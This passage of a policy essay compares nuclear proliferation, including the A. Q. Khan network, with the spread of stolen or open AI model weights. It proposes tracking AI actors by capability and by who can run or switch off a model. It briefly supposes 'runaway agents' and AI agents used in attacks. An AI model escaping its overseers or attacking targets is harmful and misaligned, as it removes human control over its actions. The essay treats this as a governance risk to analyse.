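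That change was sudden, but the weapons were large objects in known places, and Moscow kept control of the launch codes. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the warheads to Russia. If the warheads had been model weights, the three countries could have returned the files and kept copies.

The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan is a closer parallel. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. He later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using suppliers in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. Analysts who watched only for states trying to build a bomb could have overlooked a private network selling the technology to build one.

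Even so, Khan's customers needed years to build and run centrifuges, and they had to move bulky equipment. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later without having come close to a bomb. The network's digital files were harder to contain. Investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and could not be sure who else had copies. Stolen model weights would also be hard to contain, and a thief with enough chips could use them almost immediately.

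The group of leading AI developers also changes less than the number of new companies suggests. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and the United States and China are still clearly ahead of everyone else. A list of today's leading developers will probably be mostly right in a year, but it would be a poor guide to who can use today's capabilities by then, because anyone with enough chips to run a downloaded model will have them.

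The assumption that the actors stay fixed is therefore reasonable for the race at the frontier over the next year or so, weaker for questions about who controls a developer, and nearly useless for open-weight models and runaway agents.

### What to track instead of names

Where names are unreliable, analysts can define what they are looking for by its capabilities and by who can direct it:

| Question about a named actor | What to track instead | Possible evidence |
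|---|---|---|
| Which companies are at the frontier? | Every model that passes a fixed test of a dangerous capability, whoever built it | Tests by government institutes |
| Who owns the model? | Everyone who can run it, change it or switch it off | Licence conditions, contracts, court filings |
| Which companies have the most chips? | Large clusters and whoever is using them now | Satellite images, rental agreements |
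| Which company will catch up next? | Researchers who have trained frontier models, and where they go | Job changes, researchers who stop publishing |
| Which state carried out the attack? | AI agents that could have reached the target, and who was supervising them | Victims' reports, developers' logs |

The second row would have captured what happened to Fable 5 on 12 June, when the government in effect gained the power to switch the model off. The government kept a version of that power after lifting the controls. A list of owners would have shown no change, because Anthropic owned the model throughout.

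A government that monitored every AI researcher's job changes would intrude on thousands of innocent people and might drive some of them abroad, spreading the knowledge it was trying to track. It would get much of the same warning by counting moves between organisations, without keeping files on individuals.

Tracking actors by name is still useful for some purposes. Analysts can learn a company's habits, such as how long it usually tests a model before release, and a change in those habits may be informative. But each profile needs an expiry date, and analysts should review it early if the company merges, loses many of its senior researchers or comes under new government restrictions.
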